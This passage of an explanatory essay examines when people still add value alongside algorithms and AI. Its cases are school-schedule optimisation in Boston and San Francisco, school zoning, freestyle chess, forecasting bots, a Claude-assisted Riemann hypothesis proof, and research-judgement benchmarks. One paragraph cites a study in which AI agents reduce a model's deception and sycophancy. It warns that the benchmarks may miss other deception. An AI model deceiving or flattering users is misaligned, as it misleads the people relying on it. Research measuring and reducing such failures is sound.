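According to UVA Darden, the business school where Delarue now teaches, he, Martin and Zhen Lian changed their approach after Boston. They used a much simpler estimate of transport costs, so the software could find a schedule in tens of seconds instead of 30 minutes. The software also produced a few thousand schedules that would keep bus costs under control, rather than a single best one. Officials could tick boxes in a Google spreadsheet to choose constraints and see the best schedules that met them.

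Ticking boxes narrows a long list quickly. If each constraint ruled out half of the remaining schedules, 2,000 would shrink to about 31 after six ticks and to one after 11. Officials could therefore discover early that their constraints were incompatible, and untick the ones that mattered least. They would still need the researchers' help with any constraint that had no box.

The chosen timetable had three start times: 7:50, 8:40 and 9:30. It also made many neighbouring elementary schools finish together so that their teachers could attend training at the same time. Nobody could have derived this aim from bus costs, and it is a good example of what officials can add when they have many affordable schedules to choose from.

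*Algorithmic Precision and Human Decision*, the paper by Delarue, Lian and Martin, reports that the project updated the schedules of all 133 schools in 2021 and saved over $5 million a year, but the district's announcement gave lower figures. SFUSD (2021) counted 127 schools, of which 48 would keep their start times and 79 would change them, 15 by an hour or more. It forecast a saving of about $3 million a year. Three schools did not move to their new times until autumn 2022 (SFUSD, 2022).

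The savings are also measured against the old timetable, so they show that the district did better with an optimiser than before, but not that the officials improved on the optimiser's own choice. Adding constraints cannot make the cheapest schedule any cheaper, so the officials' contribution has to lie in other outcomes, such as teachers' training and families' reactions.

### Why waiting can matter more than computing time

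In an earlier abstract of the paper, Lian calls the relationship between policymakers and researchers a chicken-and-egg dilemma. Policymakers understand the aims and constraints but cannot compute a schedule, while researchers can compute one but don't know which aims and constraints to include. Policymakers often need to see a schedule before they can say what is wrong with it, and researchers need to hear what is wrong before they can produce a better one.

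Delarue, Lian and Martin built a simple mathematical model of two teams with complementary expertise, each depending on the other's progress. They conclude that reducing this dependence matters more than making either team more productive. In practice, that means investing in interactive tools before faster algorithms.

A simplified calculation, which is not their model, shows how this can happen. Suppose officials need one day to examine a schedule and think of a new condition, and researchers need one day to add it. Each side also waits three days for the other to be available. Each round takes eight days, so ten rounds take 80.

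| Change | Time for ten rounds |
|---|---|
| None | 80 days |
| Researchers work twice as fast | 75 days |
| Officials handle eight rounds alone, at one day each | 24 days |

Cutting the computing time from 30 minutes to 30 seconds would save only about five hours over ten rounds. Most of the time saved comes from meetings that are no longer needed.

But the officials' independence also depends on speed. Officials who had to wait 30 minutes after each tick would probably try fewer combinations, and the paper describes the interactive tools as building on a fast algorithm. The approach also requires a sufficiently accurate cost estimate. If a schedule looked cheap in the spreadsheet but needed 30 extra buses, letting officials choose it by themselves would only help them make a mistake sooner. San Francisco's savings suggest that the simpler estimate was adequate there.

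The model also treats the policymakers as one team with a shared goal. This is reasonable for a few officials trying to agree on a schedule before a deadline, but much less so for a whole city's parents.

### What families thought a year later

In spring 2022, San Francisco surveyed families and staff at its elementary and K–8 schools, which teach children up to about age 14. The survey covered about 27,000 people, according to the paper. INFORMS's *New Analytics Breakthrough Shows U.S. Schools Can Adopt Later Start Times* (2025), a press release from the journal's publisher, reports that a majority approved of the changes.

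The responses were more mixed than this suggests. Patel's *Surprise?* reports that the survey received 6,304 responses, 531 of which left the satisfaction question blank. If the 27,000 were the people invited, about 23 per cent responded. Average satisfaction was 3.26, slightly above neutral, on a scale from 1 (very unsatisfied) to 5 (very satisfied).

Satisfaction depended heavily on whether people got the start time they wanted:

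| Parents whose school had their | Average satisfaction |
|---|---|
| First choice | 4.09 |
| Second choice | 2.73 |
| Third choice | 1.84 |

If everyone who rated the timetable had also ranked the three times, these averages would imply that between 39 and 63 per cent got their first choice. Some may have come to prefer their school's time after a year with it.

Average satisfaction also differed between ethnic groups. It was 3.68 for Pacific Islander respondents, 3.41 for Asian, 3.24 for white, 2.98 for African American and 2.90 for American Indian or Alaskan Native respondents. Patel adjusted the overall average in several ways to match the district's population, and it changed by no more than 0.04. These adjustments cannot show whether unhappy people were more likely to reply than others in the same group. Response rates at individual schools ranged from under 10 to almost 50 per cent,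 and satisfaction was slightly lower at schools with higher response rates.

The survey is decent evidence that most elementary families found the timetable acceptable. It is weak evidence that the interactive method was the reason, because it did not measure how satisfied the same people had been before, or would have been with a schedule the optimiser chose alone. It also left out families with children only in high school, although the law's main purpose was to let teenagers sleep later.

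### How comparable the two cities were

The researchers changed their method between the two projects, but much else differed as well:

| | Boston | San Francisco |
|---|---|---|
| Legal requirement for later starts | No | Yes, by July 2022 |
| Existing routines | Schools open as usual | Schools returning from remote teaching |
| Notice before the first day | About nine months | Less than three months |
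| Schools with a new start time | 84% | 62% of those counted |
| Large changes | 17 elementary schools by two hours or more | 15 schools by an hour or more |

Boston responded to angry parents by keeping its old timetable. The law ruled this out in San Francisco, where officials facing similar anger would have had to find another way to comply. Many families there had also spent over a year away from their usual morning routine, which Delarue called "an opportunity to start with a clean slate".

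The changes in San Francisco were smaller, which may be partly due to the method. According to INFORMS, officials could see how much each schedule would disrupt existing routines. However, the old start times ran from 7:40 to 9:30 and the new ones from 7:50 to 9:30, so no school could have moved by two hours. Boston's researchers would have needed an explicit limit to rule out changes that large.

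ABC7 News reported that many parents also complained about San Francisco's timetable at a school board meeting in May 2021. SFUSD's *School Start and End Times for 2025-26* still lists all three times.

It is unclear whether families had more say in San Francisco. Drossman and colleagues, who used a small version of this problem in their simulated conversations, write that parents and principals used the interactive tools to explore possible schedules. Darden and the paper's abstract mention only policymakers. If officials did most of the exploring, the method may have helped them anticipate objections without giving parents much influence.

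Education Next looked at three other districts that moved high school start times later despite complaints from families. Saint Paul, in Minnesota, postponed the change several times, tested it at one school and gave families years of notice. In Fort Wayne, Indiana, the local YMCA expanded its after-school programme from at most 350 children to 1,200. Kanawha County, in West Virginia, went ahead without formally asking parents first, which one board member later regretted. These cases suggest that an uproar is normal and that childcare, patience or a determined school board can get a new timetable adopted, which makes it harder to attribute San Francisco's success to its spreadsheet.

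### Missing constraints or conflicting interests

Boston's optimiser may have solved the wrong problem. Ito points out that the researchers could have added constraints to prevent extreme cases, such as schools that finished at 1:30. Goodman thinks that a plan with more weight on stability, especially for families with children at different schools, might have won more support. If so, people needed to see a draft earlier, say what was wrong with it and have the algorithm run again.

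The other reading is that families wanted incompatible things. The Boston Globe's *Computers can solve your problem. You may not like the answer* (2018) describes "a fundamentally human conflict" that no amount of computing could resolve. Goodman also takes this possibility seriously, noting that more stability would have meant less equity. Goodman adds that people who lose from a change will probably object however well it is explained. Bertsimas told K-12 Dive that when a change harms your own children, "it is hard to see the big picture".

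The evidence about why people opposed the plan is mixed. Ito writes that nearly everyone in a photograph of the protesting parents was white, although white families made up only about 15 per cent of the district. This fits the idea that families with good start times were defending them. But the Boston branch of the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, also opposed the plan, because parents of colour were more likely to have low-wage jobs with inflexible hours. This objection concerned a hardship the plan had left out, and the NAACP raised it on behalf of people the plan was supposed to help.

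Both readings are probably partly right. A two-hour change is bad for almost any family, and an optimiser that penalised such changes might have found a much less disruptive plan with a few more buses. Some disagreement would have remained, because early starts help some parents get to work and late starts help others. The researchers could estimate how much by rerunning the Boston model with a one-hour limit on changes and a penalty for separating siblings' schedules. If costs and late dismissals hardly rose, missing constraints would explain most of the failure. If they rose a lot, the city would have had to choose which families to disappoint.

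### Choosing which constraint to relax

San Francisco faced this kind of choice more directly when it redesigned its system for assigning children to schools. Since 2011, an algorithm had matched children to schools using families' stated preferences. As *What If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices?* (2020) recounts, the district hoped this would produce diverse classrooms and fair access to good schools. By 2018 its board had voted to replace the system. Many families were unhappy with it. Their preferences were also segregated by race and income, so following them worked against the district's aims. Asking families what they wanted for their own children did not reveal what the city as a whole should do.

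The board then approved a plan for zones, each containing several schools among which the families living there could choose. Yahyazadeh Jeloudar, Mentzer and Lo, in *Optimization Meets Participation*, describe how they helped to design the boundaries. Let x(u, z) be 1 if a small area u belongs to zone z and 0 otherwise. Each area must belong to exactly one zone, so

Σ_z x(u, z) = 1 for every area u.

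Each zone also had to be in one piece, have roughly enough school places, and contain a similar mix of students by race and income. No map satisfied all of the district's ideal constraints, which included exact racial balance, so someone had to decide which to loosen and by how much. For example, the district could require each zone's share of low-income students to be within 5 percentage points of the citywide share, or within 15. A wider margin allows more compact zones but also more segregation.

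Yahyazadeh Jeloudar and colleagues found that people could rarely say in advance how strict such a rule should be, so they had district staff propose or change constraints and then used software to look for maps that met them. Staff could see the consequences before revising the constraints again. This is interactive optimisation, used here to remove or weaken constraints as well as to add missing ones.

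In simulations, only the plans with six or seven large zones reduced both the number of high-poverty schools and the share of historically underserved students in them. A plan with 18 smaller zones assigned many more children to a school within half a mile of home. Parents who understood these figures could still prefer different maps, depending on whether they cared more about a short walk or mixed schools. The district planned to introduce zones in the 2026–27 school year.

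Some projects try to settle such disagreements with weights from a survey. *A community-driven optimization framework for redrawing school attendance boundaries* (2025) used input from policymakers and residents in a large district with mixed political views. It acknowledges that its team only partly explored how survey-derived weights might affect the results. Suppose 60 per cent of respondents care most about short journeys and 40 per cent about mixed schools. Weights of 0.6 and 0.4 give both groups some influence, while a majority vote would give the second group none. If only a quarter of families reply, either rule may favour those with time to fill in the form.

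## Comparisons over time: what people still add as AI systems improve

San Francisco's school officials worked with software from 2020 and 2021. A current AI system could probably do more of their work, such as suggesting without being asked that neighbouring schools finish at the same time. The gain from adding a person may therefore be temporary. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* predicts this for tasks with right answers, where complementarity can occur only while an AI is good enough to help but not good enough to take over.

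People have kept measuring performance in chess, forecasting and mathematics as AI has improved, so these fields can help show whether people still add anything. But only the chess events regularly set human–computer teams against computers playing alone. Most of the other measurements compare people with AI, which can show that one has caught up with the other but not whether they would do better together.

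### Freestyle chess

In freestyle chess, an entrant can be a person, a computer or any mix of the two. The formal objective is complete and everyone accepts it, so there are no missing constraints for a human partner to supply, and they can contribute only skill.

The first event of the best-known freestyle chess series took place online in 2005. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) reports that two amateurs rated 1685 and 1398 won it using three computers, beating teams of strong grandmasters on the way. Two entries running Hydra, a specialised chess machine, missed the quarter-finals. Their team blamed one of these results partly on software installed two days before the start, according to ChessBase's *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament*. A team running Hydra then won the second event, according to ChessBase's *Zor_champ wins Second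 PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament*.

In a later event, chess programs playing alone made up 30 to 50 per cent of the preliminary field, but only two reached the final, according to ChessBase. If that final had ten places, as the 2007 final did, a proportional share would have been three to five. In 2007, a 32-processor machine playing alone won the qualifier (Nickel, *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament*) but came sixth in the final. The winners were Vasik Rajlich, who wrote the program Rybka, and his wife Iweta, an international master (Nickel, 2007, *Rajlich wins Sixth PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament*).

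These results suggest that people still added something in 2007, but they don't isolate how much people contributed. Teams also differed in hardware, programs and prepared openings, and a final has few games. A cleaner test would give two entrants the same program and machine, but give only one a human partner.

The moves in games provide more data than the results. In *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, the computer scientist Kenneth Regan used Rybka 3, a strong chess program, to assess the play of freestyle teams and of computers. Many teams had used early versions of Rybka, which might have biased the assessment, so Regan repeated it with Stockfish 4, a program with a different ancestry. He also included computer tournaments from the five years after the last freestyle event, a choice that favoured the computers. Positions in the teams' games offered fewer reasonable moves than positions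 in games between computers alone. People were evidently influencing the play, though this does not show that they were improving it.

The same human partner can go from useful to harmful as the program improves. Suppose a program makes a losing mistake in 40 per cent of its games. Its partner catches a quarter of these mistakes, but ruins 2 per cent of all games by overruling good moves. In 100 games, the partner saves ten and ruins two. If a better program makes a losing mistake in 4 per cent of games, the partner saves one and still ruins two. The partner helps only while the program's rate of losing mistakes is above 0.02 / 0.25, or 8 per cent.

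The freestyle series ended in 2008, so its results cannot show how often people can still correct today's programs. As programs approach perfect play, chess becomes more like the delivery round with an exact optimiser, where nobody can improve the score.

### Professional forecasters and bots

Forecasting questions also have right answers, but the relevant information is open-ended, so people might know something that a model does not. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, regularly compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots, which are programs that use AI models to research a question and estimate a probability. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the bot team's average score against the professionals. A score of zero would mean that the two teams did equally well:

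| Period | Bot team's score per question | Professionals significantly better? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The summer difference is tiny compared with the variation between questions (p = 0.935). But four of the ten professionals individually beat every bot, and professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring. Each period had its own questions and bots, so small changes mean little, but the change between mid-2025 and 2026 is too large to dismiss.

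Other comparisons point the same way. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compared models with superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of accuracy. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) withdrew his view from a year earlier that the best language models could not compete with the best people on social and political questions. He works with a company that builds forecasting agents, so he has an interest in their success. In late August, AI agents held five of the top ten places, including first, in that summer's Metaculus Cup, which was open to people and machines.

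None of these comparisons included a mixed team, and near-equality does not make one pointless. If two unbiased forecasters have errors of the same typical size, the mean squared error of their plain average is

(1 + ρ) / 2

times that of either forecaster, where ρ is the error correlation. A correlation of 0.5 would cut the error by a quarter. At 0.963, the correlation that *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* found between people and GPT-5 on ForecastBench, the cut would be less than 2 per cent. A mixed team of professionals and bots could therefore be well worth having or almost worthless, depending on a correlation that the Metaculus scores do not reveal.

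More members don't guarantee a better forecast either. When Wilson pooled all 274 bots instead of the best ten, the score fell to −12.08.

ForecastBench's questions about prediction markets are the closest thing to a test of adding AI to human judgement. Forecasters receive the current market price, which pools the views of many traders, and can copy it or change it. Dominus (2026) calculated in *The Copier Line* that 442 of the 527 forecasters tested by 11 August 2026 had scored worse than the price they were given. None had reliably beaten it once Dominus allowed for the number of tests, although one AI system and the superforecasters' median came close. This suggests that simply revising a crowd's estimate is unlikely to improve it, but a good market is hard to beat, and the benchmark did not let people and models exchange reasons.

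### Guiding Claude to the Riemann hypothesis

A computer can check a mathematical answer that no person could have found. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had worked on the proof with Claude, the company's AI model.

*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces much of Alpöge's account. The timeline runs from 6 October, when OpenAI announced a related argument, to 16 November. Alpöge first tried to combine two very different ideas in a simplified version of the problem, then steered the work to a full-scale setting that resembled it. After that, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". For example, the argument links many copies of a construction called a theta lift, and Claude proposed that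 the chain's length should be the square root of the length of the sum under study. Much of this later work was in an area of number theory that Alpöge did not know well.

By this account, his guidance still mattered for choosing which ideas to combine and where to apply them, but largely stopped mattering for carrying them out. The formal objective was fixed from the start, so he contributed skill at searching, as did the users who chose which part of a delivery map the Mitsubishi software should search.

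Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, argues that current AI could not have found the proof alone, because it took months of guidance from an exceptionally talented mathematician. That guidance does not establish that Claude needed it, because nobody ran Claude from the same starting point without Alpöge. A clean rerun is now difficult because future models may learn from the published proof.

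In two other cases, models worked with less guidance. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that an attempt at the Riemann hypothesis had led Claude to a new result on a related problem. According to MindStudio, the employee who prompted it was not a mathematician and mostly sent encouragement. Alpöge and a colleague examined the result only afterwards. In October, OpenAI released hundreds of mathematical results, most of them from a single prompt, according to a guide to the reactions in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026). Some new mathematics clearly doesn't require expert guidance. The Riemann hypothesis may have required it in autumn 2026 but no longer a year later.

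People also had to check that the proof proved the right statement. It was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how volunteers certified it within a day. Mathlib, a shared library of formal mathematics, already contained a statement of the hypothesis that experts had vetted. Dozens of people compiled the code, two independent tools confirmed that it proved exactly that statement, and several separate checkers accepted the proof. Once people had agreed on the statement, nobody needed to judge the 17 million lines individually.

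Besides correctness, mathematicians wanted a proof that people can understand and learn from, which Lean doesn't check. Torres quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson saying that mathematicians "won't be satisfied with 17 million lines of Lean", and reports that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Progress on this aim may also be quick. In the account that Mowshowitz reproduces, Alpöge expects the argument to become much simpler very soon. However, a shorter proof is not necessarily a clear one, and mathematicians will have to judge clarity themselves.

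### Research judgement without an agreed test

No computer can check which of two research proposals is better. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) presents a benchmark built from such choices. Claude wrote proposals for AI safety research. Four experienced researchers scored the proposals in each set from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark keeps 92 pairs of proposals for which the researchers were strongly confident and the scores differed by at least two points.

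The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, chose the researchers' preferred proposal 60 per cent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 per cent for other researchers. With so few pairs, each model's score has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so 60 per cent is barely distinguishable from guessing. Fable 5 reached 69 per cent on 74 pairs in which the proposals addressed different questions. When both addressed the same question, models seemed to give too much weight to how well each proposal answered it.

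The human figure also needs careful interpretation, partly because the benchmark covers cases on which people agree unusually well. Agreement among researchers was only 53 per cent before discussion. It rose to 68 per cent for strongly confident judgements after discussion, and requiring a two-point gap raised it further. Baig and colleagues also estimated agreement by taking each proposal's score from a randomly chosen researcher in the other discussion pair. Counting only pairs of proposals that the same researcher had scored gives 83 per cent, but covers just 50 of the 92 pairs.

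Two other models, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol, scored near chance, although both were among the best on general tests of AI agents. The margins of error are too wide to rank individual models, but almost none did clearly better than chance. Baig and colleagues still think that future models could close the gap with people.

By contrast, some research problems have a score. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner asked AI agents to reduce ten failures in a model that public benchmarks can measure, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents proposed training methods and data to do this while largely preserving the model's general abilities. The strongest methods reduced the targeted failures significantly.

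Difficulty probably doesn't explain the difference from TASTE, since people find it far harder to prove the Riemann hypothesis than to choose between two proposals. An agent with a benchmark can try a method, see the score and try again. But people had already decided what to improve when they selected the ten failures and the benchmarks. A method that scores well may still miss a form of deception that the benchmarks don't cover.

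Other studies suggest that "research judgement" covers several abilities. The best model in *TasteVal* (2026) exceeded the expert baseline at designing experiments once someone had chosen the problem. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) compared models with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to choose better questions. These results fit the idea that people's remaining advantage is in deciding which questions are worth asking.

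*IdeaTaste* (2026) fits that idea less well. Shanshan Zhong and colleagues gave six language models the research literature up to 2025 and compared over 90,000 of the models' proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched researchers' broad directions but did much worse at matching their concrete approaches. The benchmark scores proposals by how closely they resemble what researchers did, so an excellent but unusual proposal would score low.

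TASTE has a similar weakness. Its labels record experts' preferences, but some of the experts' disagreements were about whether a technique would work, which later experiments could settle. A model that judged this better than the experts might score badly. Because the labels mix judgements about facts that nobody knows yet with opinions about what matters, a low score does not show which of the two a model falls short on.

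### A lasting role or a shrinking one

People may keep a role wherever the goal is theirs to state. Alternatively, that role may shrink too, as AI systems learn to infer goals. The courier's round shows how inference could make a person's input unnecessary. Take the earlier figures, in which waking the night worker is as bad as 30 minutes of driving if it matters, and let p be the software's probability that it does. The expected costs in minutes are

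- 212 + 30p for the fastest round
- 219 for the quiet round
- 213 + 7p for asking first and then choosing.

Asking is best only when p is between about 0.04 and 0.86. If the software can work out from past deliveries and complaints that p is 0.95, it should choose the quiet round without asking. If its probabilities are reliable, it will be right 19 times in 20.

If people's role shrinks in this way, each new generation of AI should ask fewer questions and receive fewer corrections on the same set of ill-defined problems, and should agree more often with experts on benchmarks such as TASTE. Some earlier results fit this prediction. AssistanceZero inferred a height limit from a single broken block, software learned the order of delivery zones from Amazon's drivers, and newer models narrowed the gap between a plain chatbot and a specialised agent in the simulated school district.

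If stating the goal remains a human task, people should need to correct errors of fact and poor searching less often, but their corrections about values should level off instead of disappearing. Someone would still need to tell the software that the night worker had taken a day job, at least until its data included the change. Someone would also have to decide that a morning's lost sleep is worth 30 minutes of driving, because better data about the customer can show how much the noise disturbs them but not how much the company ought to care. If the sleep were worth only five minutes, the company should never choose the quiet round, which takes seven minutes longer.

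The evidence so far suggests that people's role will shrink when an AI serves one person with stable preferences, but last when circumstances are new or people's wishes conflict. An AI that inferred every Boston parent's wishes perfectly would still have found that some wanted early school starts and others late ones. It might have proposed a compromise that most of them preferred to the School Committee's choice. The committee would then add nothing to parents' satisfaction, but residents could still want elected or appointed people to make the decision and answer for it.
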